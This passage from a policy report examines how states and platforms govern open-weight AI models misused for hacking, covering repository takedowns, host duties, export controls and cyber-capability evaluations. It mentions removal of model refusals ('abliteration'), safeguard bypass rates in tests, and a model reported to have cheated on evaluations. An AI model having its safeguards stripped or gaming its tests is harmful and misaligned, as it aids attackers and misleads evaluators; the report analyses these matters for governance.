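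Many security researchers objected. Some thought the patch had removed any reason to delete the code, and accused GitHub of a double standard because it had left up similar code for patched flaws in other companies' products. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argued in CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* that a public exploit can push organisations to install patches. The security company Tenable complained in *GitHub's Role in and Responsibility to the Security Community* that defenders could not analyse the code while attackers kept breaking into servers.

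GitHub also had defenders. Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021) pointed out that a patch protects only those who install it, and that tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched. Other analysts noted that small organisations could not patch quickly. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary thought researchers should keep exploits private and publish defensive advice based on them. Jang accepted the removal and said he had wanted to warn people before it was too late.

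Both sides probably overstated the removal's effect. The code was still available on GitLab, a competing site, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021), so researchers could still study it and criminals could still adapt it. The Chinese group already had a working exploit and did not need Jang's. At most, the removal briefly slowed some less capable attackers.

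In late April 2021, GitHub published a draft of its revised policy and invited comments until 1 June. Mike Hanley, its chief security officer, distinguished actively harmful content from "at-rest code in support of security research" in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021). GitHub announced the final version on 4 June in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). The policy explicitly permits dual-use material, meaning code useful to both attackers and defenders, and assumes that people who post it mean well.

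GitHub can still restrict content in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when an ongoing attack uses the site to deliver malware or an exploit. It normally starts by requiring users to log in to see the content. It disables or removes content only as a last resort and does not try to purge every copy. It lifts restrictions when feasible and lets the owner appeal.

Jang's code probably would not meet this test. Hackers were exploiting the same flaws, but there is no sign that a large campaign was downloading his copy from GitHub. If one had been, GitHub would probably have had to disable the code, because he had posted it as a gist, a short standalone snippet that GitHub cannot put behind a login.

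Under GitHub's policy, a sensible test for AI models seems to be whether the attack depends on the copy the repository is serving now. Malware that downloads a tool from GitHub onto each new victim's computer stops working when GitHub removes the tool, but removing a model does not hinder a hacker who has already saved a copy. The policy does not clearly cover espionage, because GitHub defines the harm it acts against as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss, and a spy who copies a ministry's documents may cause none of these.

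### Hugging Face's rules and removals

Hugging Face's ban is broader. It prohibits content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems, and content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, part of an archive of companies' terms. Unlike GitHub's ban, the clause has no exception for security research. Read literally, it could cover many ordinary programming models, because nearly all of them can write malware unless they refuse.

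Hugging Face narrows the ban by judging flagged models case by case. It may make a model less visible instead of deleting it, and it can also disable content or suspend the account. This discretion gives it more flexibility than GitHub but makes its decisions harder to predict. A user who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

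Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, describes Hugging Face's uneven record of removing models modified for hacking. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3, a capable open-weight model, that its uploader had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up behind a form asking users to accept conditions. A version from a different uploader also stayed up. It was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its creators claimed to have used it to make working ransomware. When Stokel-Walker asked, Hugging Face did not explain why it had treated the models differently.

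These models can cause harm. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 could develop exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts and, in a separate test, complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed. But the developer of Heretic, a popular tool for removing refusals, argues that an altered model simply answers questions. ThreatDown, a security company, counted more than 6,000 models on the site with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", and 22 million downloads of them in 30 days. That shows strong demand, but one user or automated system can account for many downloads, and the figure does not measure how many people wanted the models for hacking.

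A rule against models advertised for attacks is relatively cheap to enforce and doesn't restrict most lawful research, but an uploader can evade it by publishing the same weights under a blander name. A test of what each model can do would be harder to evade, but it would be expensive and would also catch strong general-purpose models. The narrower rule is reasonable for a repository, as long as nobody expects it to stop a state-backed group.

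Removal works better when the file itself attacks whoever downloads it. In May 2026 Hugging Face took down a repository that posed as an OpenAI release and installed password-stealing software. The repository had logged 244,000 downloads by then, according to CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026). The removal came late for those users but directly protected everyone who had not yet downloaded the file.

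Removal works poorly against determined users. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, it gave uploaders a short time before deletion, and users organised to save the models and upload them elsewhere. More than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A repository that intends to remove an attack model should delete it before announcing the removal, and should tell other repositories which file to look for.

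Hugging Face's public procedure for reporting a repository also does not suit an emergency. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a report opens a public discussion, which is a fair way to argue about whether a model breaks the rules but could alert the hackers if the report concerns an attack in progress.

### Luo's proposal to scale the duties

A state that accepts a duty of due diligence can carry it out by regulating these companies. Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026) proposes a framework for doing so. It is aimed at operations that harm another state without clearly breaking the rules on force or intervention, including hacking campaigns whose effects accumulate. The state would make the rules, and what it asked of each provider would depend on five things:

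- how severe and how likely the harm is;
- what the provider knows about the risk;
- how much control it has over the infrastructure;
- what means are reasonably available to it;
- how much leverage it has over the customer or the work.

Under Luo's proposed framework, a host's duties could include identifying customers, preserving records, reporting defined kinds of high-risk activity, and making targeted suspensions. Luo proposes these duties as a way to manage risk in advance, since liability usually comes only after the harm.

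The framework would place the heaviest duties on an inference host that knows about an attack, because it can stop individual requests. A compute provider with the same knowledge would have to isolate a machine but would not have to read its contents. A repository would have few duties once a model has been downloaded, however severe the harm, because it cannot control the copy.

If a host's duties grow with its knowledge, it may avoid looking for abuse, and if they grow with its control, it may design a service that it cannot inspect. A state could reduce this problem by requiring every host to read and answer specific warnings, regardless of what else it monitors. Taking each host's means into account would still protect small companies from demands that only a large one could meet.

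### One notice, three hosts

In a hypothetical case, hackers are breaking into a hospital in state D. The country's computer emergency team sends a company in state C a notice naming an account that the team says is currently being used in the intrusion. The notice lists connection times and infected machines and includes a sample of the malware. The team asks the company to cut off the account and preserve its records, and specifies whether to act immediately or coordinate the timing with investigators. The company first confirms the sender through a published telephone number, since a rival or a hostile government could forge such a notice to shut down a legitimate customer.

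**The inference host** compares the account's traffic with the times and prompts in the notice. If they match, it copies the relevant records and revokes the account's token, preferably within a few hours. It then looks for the same prompts under other accounts, because the hackers may have stolen several. The network addresses behind those requests may belong to more victims, so the host should pass them to the emergency team in D as far as privacy law allows. It should also contact the account's owner, who may be innocent and need a new token. If another company forwarded the requests, both companies have to act, because the forwarder may be the only one that knows whose account it is.

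A host that does not normally store prompts can reasonably start recording those from the suspected account for a short period, but it has no good reason to start recording everyone's.

**The compute provider** normally cannot see the prompts, but it can check whether the rented machine was connecting to the hospital at the listed times. If so, it should disconnect the machine from the internet and preserve its disk. Deleting the machine would also stop the attack, but it would destroy evidence, possibly including the only record of what the hackers took. The customer may be a reseller with hundreds of uninvolved clients, so the provider should isolate that machine before it considers closing the whole account. It should not examine the contents of the disk until the customer consents or a court orders a search.

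**The repository** first has to work out what "serving" means. If the malware downloads a file from the account each time it infects a computer, the repository should disable that file and preserve the download records. If the account only downloaded a general-purpose model last month, the repository can preserve the records and suspend the account, but neither step will interrupt the attack. It should tell the emergency team this immediately, because the team may be losing time it could spend finding the machine that runs the model. If the account only published a general-purpose model, the repository has no reason to take the model down.

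State C needs no special law to pass on the warning and ask for help. To compel a response, it needs several distinct powers:

| What state C wants | Power it needs | Host affected |
|---|---|---|
| Existing records kept | An order to preserve specified data, available within hours | All three |
| The account or machine cut off | A temporary suspension order, with prompt review by a court | Inference host, compute provider |
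| One malicious file disabled | An order limited to that file, with a right of appeal | Repository |
| Prompts or disk contents handed over | A warrant or similar court order, and a lawful way to share the results with D | Inference host, compute provider |

Many states already have the first power. The Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that binds the United States and most European countries, requires members to be able to order that specified data be preserved quickly. An order can last up to 90 days, and members may allow it to be renewed. Members must also run a 24-hour contact point, which D could use if it has joined the treaty.

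A power to order suspension is less common and easier to abuse, because a government could claim that a dissident's account is part of an attack. The authorities in C should therefore check a foreign notice themselves before they turn it into an order. They could also protect a host from lawsuits by customers whose accounts it suspends in good faith. A short deadline is legally possible, since the EU already requires hosting services to remove terrorist content within one hour of an official order. But an hour may be too short for a small AI host to work out whether a prompt about listing files comes from a hospital's system administrator or from someone attacking the hospital.

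## How do governments control the release of open weights?

No general rule in the European Union, the United States or China prohibits a company from publishing the weights of a general-purpose model. The EU requires the developers of the most powerful models to test for certain risks and reduce them. American export controls do not cover published information, and China now makes companies register some AI technology before they export it. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

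| Jurisdiction | Measure | Status | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Lighter duties for most open models, full duties for those with systemic risk |
| United States | Exemption for published information | In force | No export licence for weights that anyone can download |
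| United States | AI diffusion rule | Issued January 2025, abandoned May 2025 | Excluded them |
| United States | Export order on Anthropic's models | Issued June 2026, withdrawn by early July | None, because the models were closed |
| United States | Blacklisting more Chinese developers | Threatened; not carried out by mid-October 2026 | Would restrict the developer's supplies, not downloads |
| United States | Frontier AI bills | Proposed | Could let the government block a release |
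| China | Registration before export | In force since 16 October 2026 | Two developers registered before releasing models |
| China | Revised export control catalogue | Proposed | Near-automatic licences for new releases; published technology exempt |

### The exemption for published information

American export controls cover software and technical know-how as well as goods. But the Export Administration Regulations, which govern items with both civilian and military uses, do not apply to most published information. Information counts as published when it is available to the public, for example on an open website, with no restrictions on passing it on. Weights that anyone can download and repost under an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence fit this description well.

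Meta's Llama models qualify less clearly for the exemption, because users must accept a licence and wait for a review. A developer that screens its users has arguably not published the model "without restrictions", so checks that make a release a little safer could also weaken the developer's claim to the exemption.

The U.S. Commerce Department can narrow the exemption for published material by regulation. It has kept export controls on some published encryption software and, since 2020, on files that let a machine make the main part of a gun, even if they are free online. It could try to write a similar exception for weights, but that would almost certainly face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

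### What the encryption cases decided

In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. Officials told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it, and he sued. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held by two votes to one that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on speech before publication. The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow and that they did not regard all software as expressive. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the appeal never produced a final decision.

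Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but would need a licence to export the same code electronically. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to the trial court without striking down the controls, and said the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it.

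Under the rules of January 2000, people could post encryption source code freely if they told the government where to find it. This duty to notify resembles what China now asks of some AI developers.

Neither case settles whether weights are speech. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way, so a court could treat weights as more like a machine than a text. Researchers do study weights and exchange findings about them, which supports the argument that weights are speech. The requirement from Junger's case may be the greater obstacle for the government. If a foreign developer offers a comparable model to everyone, officials would struggle to prove that blocking the release of an American one reduces hacking.

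A ban on downloading Chinese models would raise a different problem, because Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. But this right has limits. In 2025 the Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market.

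### Wassenaar and intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states, including the United States, Russia and most EU members but not China, that agree on which weapons and sensitive technologies to control. Its lists take effect only through each member's own laws. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spying tools to repressive governments, the members added controls related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software specially designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections, in order to take or change data or alter how a program runs.

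The members listed the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Security researchers thought the word "technology" was far too broad. A useful report about a new flaw often explains how to exploit it, so sending one to a colleague or software company abroad might require a licence. When the Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences, and Hewlett-Packard withdrew from that year's mobile hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal risk.

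The department did not adopt the proposal and renegotiated the controls with the other members. In December 2017 the members excluded from the controls technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. They also limited one of the controls to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. The United States adopted the revised version in 2021.

The Wassenaar control on systems that "generate" intrusion software could cover an AI model that writes malware, but only if the model was specially designed for that purpose, which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder was not. The Wassenaar lists also exempt software "in the public domain", meaning software available without restrictions on passing it on. A company that trained a malware-writing model would probably need a licence to sell it to one foreign client, but not to release it to everybody. Yet the open release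 is more dangerous for hacking victims because it helps more attackers. The exemption exists to protect open research, and nobody designed it with AI models in mind.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The duties bind any developer that makes a model available in the EU, even if the developer is based elsewhere. De Gregorio points out that publishing a model on Hugging Face can count as making it available, so the Act covers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

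The EU AI Act normally requires developers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts open models from the first two duties. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that permit only research or limit the number of users.

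This exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train the model, and the Commission can also designate a model that used less. Under Article 55, the developer must then:

- evaluate the model, including by simulating attacks on it;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
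- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders.

The Act's preamble names offensive cyber capabilities as one such risk. A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, requires every signatory to assess the risk that its model could help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. Signatories must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model within five days.

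**Would the Act have covered the LAMEHUG model?** Alibaba would have had no duty to evaluate the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, for hacking unless the Commission had designated it, because its estimated training effort was less than half the EU's threshold. A common estimate of training effort is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The model has about 32.5 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on roughly 23.5 trillion tokens, counting those for the general model it started from. The result is about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The commands that the model wrote for LAMEHUG were also too simple to count as large-scale, sophisticated attack capability.

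Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, make the developer withdraw or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of these powers work well on a closed model, but once an open model is published, the Commission could only stop further downloads from the developer's own page in the EU. The threat of a fine is therefore most useful before publication.

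### The gaps that De Gregorio found

De Gregorio argues that the Act and the third draft of its Code are written largely for closed models, whose developers control access. The draft Code's measures against theft of unreleased weights become irrelevant once the developer publishes the weights. A duty to watermark output also makes little sense for a model whose users can disable the watermark, so De Gregorio thinks this duty should fall on the companies that offer finished applications.

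These criticisms still hold for the final text, but another holds only in part. De Gregorio found the term "free and open-source" ambiguous. If it required published training data, most open-weight models would lose the exemption and face the full duties for systemic risk, while a looser reading might let dangerous models escape scrutiny. But under Article 53 as adopted, the exemption requires publishing the weights and some information, not the training data. The duties for systemic risk also depend on a model's capabilities rather than its licence, so a developer that fails to qualify as open source faces only some extra documentation duties.

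De Gregorio also calls computing thresholds an imperfect measure of danger, since they can miss an efficient model that is good at hacking. The Commission can designate such a model, but this helps only if somebody has tested it. Under the Commission's guidelines, people who alter a model generally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does this and uploads the model for hackers normally has no duties under this part of the Act.

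Of the regimes discussed here, the AI Act comes closest to the "appropriate measures" that the International Law Commission's articles call for against significant cross-border harm. It includes an enforceable requirement that developers look for risks of misuse before harm occurs. But it covers only risks to the EU. A developer need not assess what its model could do to a ministry in Kyiv, and the Act does not require the European authorities that receive developers' reports to pass them to victims outside the EU. An EU state that wanted to rely on the Act as proof of its diligence would need to add a way to share those reports with such victims.

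### The American rule that left open weights out

The United States came closest to a general control on weights in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. The rule required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models to almost any country. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains that it covered those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Companies based in 18 allied and partner countries could get the weights without a licence if they stored them securely. Officials would presume against granting a licence to anyone else.

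The rule excluded open weights, however powerful the model. It also excluded any closed model less capable than the best open one, because there is little point in restricting a model when a better one is openly available. One open release could therefore remove the controls from several closed models. At the time, no known open model had been trained with 10²⁶ operations.

In the rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also warned compute providers that helping certain foreign customers train a controlled model could amount to aiding a violation if the customer then exported the model without a licence (BIS, 2025). Providers were to ask such customers about their plans. This duty resembles due diligence in form, but it applied to training, so a hacking group running a finished model would not have triggered it.

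In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The exemption for published information still applied.

### The June 2026 order on closed models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could receive its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

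The department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that could help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown considers both uses new. The rule names particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to the whole world. The letter also treated answering requests over the internet as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

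On 26 June the department let trusted partners use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. It had withdrawn the whole order by 6 July, according to that day's issue of 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the Chinese city of Shenzhen.

Such an order could not have switched off a model whose weights were already published. But officials could try to send a similar letter while a developer is still preparing to release the weights. That would be the kind of restraint before publication that Bernstein challenged, and no court has decided whether it would be lawful for weights.

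This was also the American measure most like due diligence, because officials had a specific warning about hacking and acted on it quickly. But they were protecting American security, and the order lasted only a few weeks, so it is weak evidence of how the United States would treat a foreign victim's complaint.

### Threats against Chinese developers

The Entity List is an American blacklist. Companies normally need a licence to send anyone on it goods, software or technology covered by US export regulations. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan 2026) reported in June that a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

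A month later the tone had changed. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), a White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of large-scale "distillation" (training a model on the answers of a competitor's model). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Moonshot was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which independent rankings placed among the world's best models.

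The accusation concerned intellectual property, not hacking. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. American businesses also had reasons to object, since many use Chinese models. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) reports that a coalition of 76 technology companies responded with an open letter supporting open weights.

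*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that none of the threatened listings had happened by 15 October. The US government was relying instead on procurement bans and support for American open models, while companies such as Anthropic made their own models harder to copy.

Adding a developer to the US Entity List would have a limited effect on its open weights. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025 and has continued to publish its GLM models, including GLM-5.3, which users modified to remove its refusals. The list restricts what a company can buy from American suppliers. It does not prohibit Americans from downloading the company's models or require anyone to look for hackers who use them. Full financial sanctions would go further, although the exemption for informational materials might still protect free downloads.

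In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that compares Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which spread through American networks before Congress paid to remove it. The report finds that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Its non-binding recommendations include an American alternative, better knowledge of which models organisations run, and more sharing of threat information. Sharing threat information could help hacking victims, but the report focuses mainly on American dependence and the copying of American models.

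Controls on chips probably have more effect on future releases than any of these threats. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a November rule that covers sales to independently owned data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which normally publishes a major model every six months, expects to take a year or more between models if it loses all access to computing power abroad. A delay would give defenders more time, but the controls restrict a rival's whole industry and do not affect the models hackers already have.

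### Bills before Congress

Congress has passed none of the main proposals on frontier AI. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. For open weights, the evaluation would have to come before publication. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. This would not obviously help a victim of LAMEHUG, because the model did what the hackers asked.

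Two narrower bills would affect hosts more directly. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items, which could include advanced chips that a foreign customer rents from a compute provider. It would hardly affect the published models that an inference host runs, since these are not controlled items. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect AI companies from antitrust claims when they share information about security risks. Uren explains that its main purpose is to help American developers stop distillation. If the final wording were broad enough, an inference host could also rely on it when warning a competitor about a hacking group's accounts.

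### China's draft export controls

China's existing AI rules are strict, but Uren notes that they mainly protect the Communist Party's control over information. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by the commerce and science ministries on 16 October, proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue.

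The draft's controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wanted to open-source a restricted AI technology would need a licence, but Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview with the commerce ministry's spokesperson, describes the licence as nearly automatic. The ministry would also exempt access through an API, an app or a website. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports.

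Two entries in China's draft deal with hacking. One would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the other would restrict the export of technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities. The spokesperson said the malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could endanger "common security" if criminals or other non-state groups obtained it.

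It is unclear how the prohibition would apply to a general programming model. Almost all such models can write some malware, so a broad reading would end open releases that the ministry says it wants to encourage. A narrow reading, limited to tools built for that purpose, would not cover Qwen2.5-Coder. Chinese officials would have the same difficulty defining what is prohibited as the Wassenaar members had in defining what to control.

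*谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to state television, lists some of the draft's numerical criteria. They include training with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than two trillion parameters and performance among the top ten models in the world. The LAMEHUG model was trained with less than a twentieth as many operations. China would also prohibit the export of models trained on "core" national data and restrict the export of those trained on "important" data, whatever their size.

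**Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.** This duty applies until the final catalogue takes effect, and covers sales of technology, licences for use abroad and changes of ownership to a foreign party. They must identify the recipient and destination country, and describe the technology and its purpose. According to 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed this process and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's models were available to foreigners long before the registration, so it did not open a new market.

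Of the draft's provisions, the malicious-code entry could best serve as an appropriate measure under the no-harm duty, because the ministry justifies it by citing the danger of attacks, including those by private groups. But much of the draft protects China's own data, infrastructure and technological position, and the catalogue also covers solar panels and gene therapy. The exemption for API access is a particular weakness because the operator in Zhuhai used that route.

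Registration gives the Chinese government more knowledge than it had when Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder. If a company described a model's hacking abilities on the form, officials could not easily deny later that they knew. They would still know nothing about a particular operation, because anyone can download the model and the company has no single recipient to name.

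## Does due diligence justify limits on open-weight release?

Due diligence does not justify a general ban on publishing weights. It gives some support to testing a model before release, and perhaps delaying it, if the model would be much better at hacking than anything people can already download. No treaty or court has established even this much, so a state that demanded such tests from another state could not cite a settled rule.

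### The argument from irreversibility

Supporters of limits can reason as follows:

1. Nobody can undo the release of open weights.
2. State-backed hackers will foreseeably misuse a capable model.
3. Measures taken after release cannot reach private copies.
4. A state that takes reasonable care must therefore act before publication.

The permanence of an open-weight release only affects when a state would have to act, and does not show that the state has a duty to act. Hardly anyone disputes that a release is permanent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 test report from the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that publishing a model with strong hacking skills creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". But a textbook on network attacks cannot be recalled either, and few people think a government must approve it before publication.

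The permanence of open-weight release also has advantages. A hospital that has downloaded a model keeps it regardless of what the developer or a foreign government later decides. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost access to Mythos and Fable at short notice in June 2026.

The claim about later measures is only partly true. No order can reach a copy on an intelligence service's own machines, but APT28 sent its requests through a company even though it could have downloaded Qwen. Defenders can also fix the flaws that a model can find, which gradually makes the model less dangerous, though not to organisations that are slow to install the fixes.

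### Is general foreseeability enough?

Since LAMEHUG, any government can foresee that some state's hackers will use some open-weight model. The International Court of Justice has required much more specific knowledge. Albania knew about a particular minefield, and Serbia should have recognised a serious risk of genocide in a particular place. If foreseeing misuse in general were enough, a state would also breach its duty by letting companies rent out servers or publish security research.

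Facts about a particular model make a better case. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. From that day, Chinese officials could hardly claim they had no reason to know what GLM-5.3 could do, though they still had no reason to know who would use it or against whom.

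That gap is probably decisive under the Corfu Channel duty. The no-harm duty concerns risks, so Z.ai's warning would count as evidence under it, if that duty covers harm done through computers.

Even then, China would have had to take only appropriate measures to prevent the harm or reduce the risk. Whether withholding the weights is appropriate depends on how much it would reduce the risk.

### How much risk does one more model add?

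Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate a release's "marginal risk", meaning the risk it adds beyond that of tools and models already available. If people can already download several comparable models, stopping one more will barely hinder anyone. A victim would also struggle to prove that the release caused its loss, the same problem that defeated Bosnia's claim for compensation.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from February. For its July report, AISI tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro (also open-weight) and several closed models on 70 of these tasks, with five attempts at each. Some tasks suited a technically trained beginner, and others normally required ten years' experience.

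AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. From the two tests, AISI estimated that open models trail by four to seven months.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and none has active defenders. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which supports the four-month figure.

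Moonshot's Kimi K3 slightly narrowed the gap with the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on the same simulated network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 browser flaws, it never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average.

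GLM-5.3 followed in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, Barry puts it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. Epoch and AISI used different measures, so the gap has not necessarily grown since July.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could in April. The paper was published for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but outsiders got similar results. The testing company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight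 model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

Some of the model's apparent skill may come from remembering code it saw in training. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Irregular found that remembered code had contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined. Such a test can overstate how well a model finds unknown flaws.

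Attackers don't always need unknown flaws, though. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the period between when a fix is published and when it reaches users. GLM-5.3 used Mozilla's published fixes and about $1,000 of computing to develop an attack on Firefox that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers compromised six recent Firefox releases this way.

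GLM-5.3's safeguards would not have stopped a determined attacker. Users can remove safeguards from open weights, and Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

A closed model with similar skills had existed for months, so the release of GLM-5.3 mainly let people use those skills without a company that could refuse requests, keep records or close accounts. That is an advantage for a spy agency that wants to hide its targets. Price matters less to such an agency. One attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $46 with GLM-5.2, and the savings become large only for a group with thousands of targets.

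The first open model to reach a new level therefore adds much more risk than the second or third. But if regulators compare each model only with the last one, every developer can say its release changes little. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound over successive releases. A regulator could guard against this by also comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of a year earlier.

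Closed models have since moved well ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a better-protected simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards disabled, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar skills could appear in the first half of 2027. However, AISI cautioned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps. A government that learned of such skills in an unreleased open model would have a better reason to intervene than China had with Qwen, because no comparable model would be available for download.

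### The case against limits

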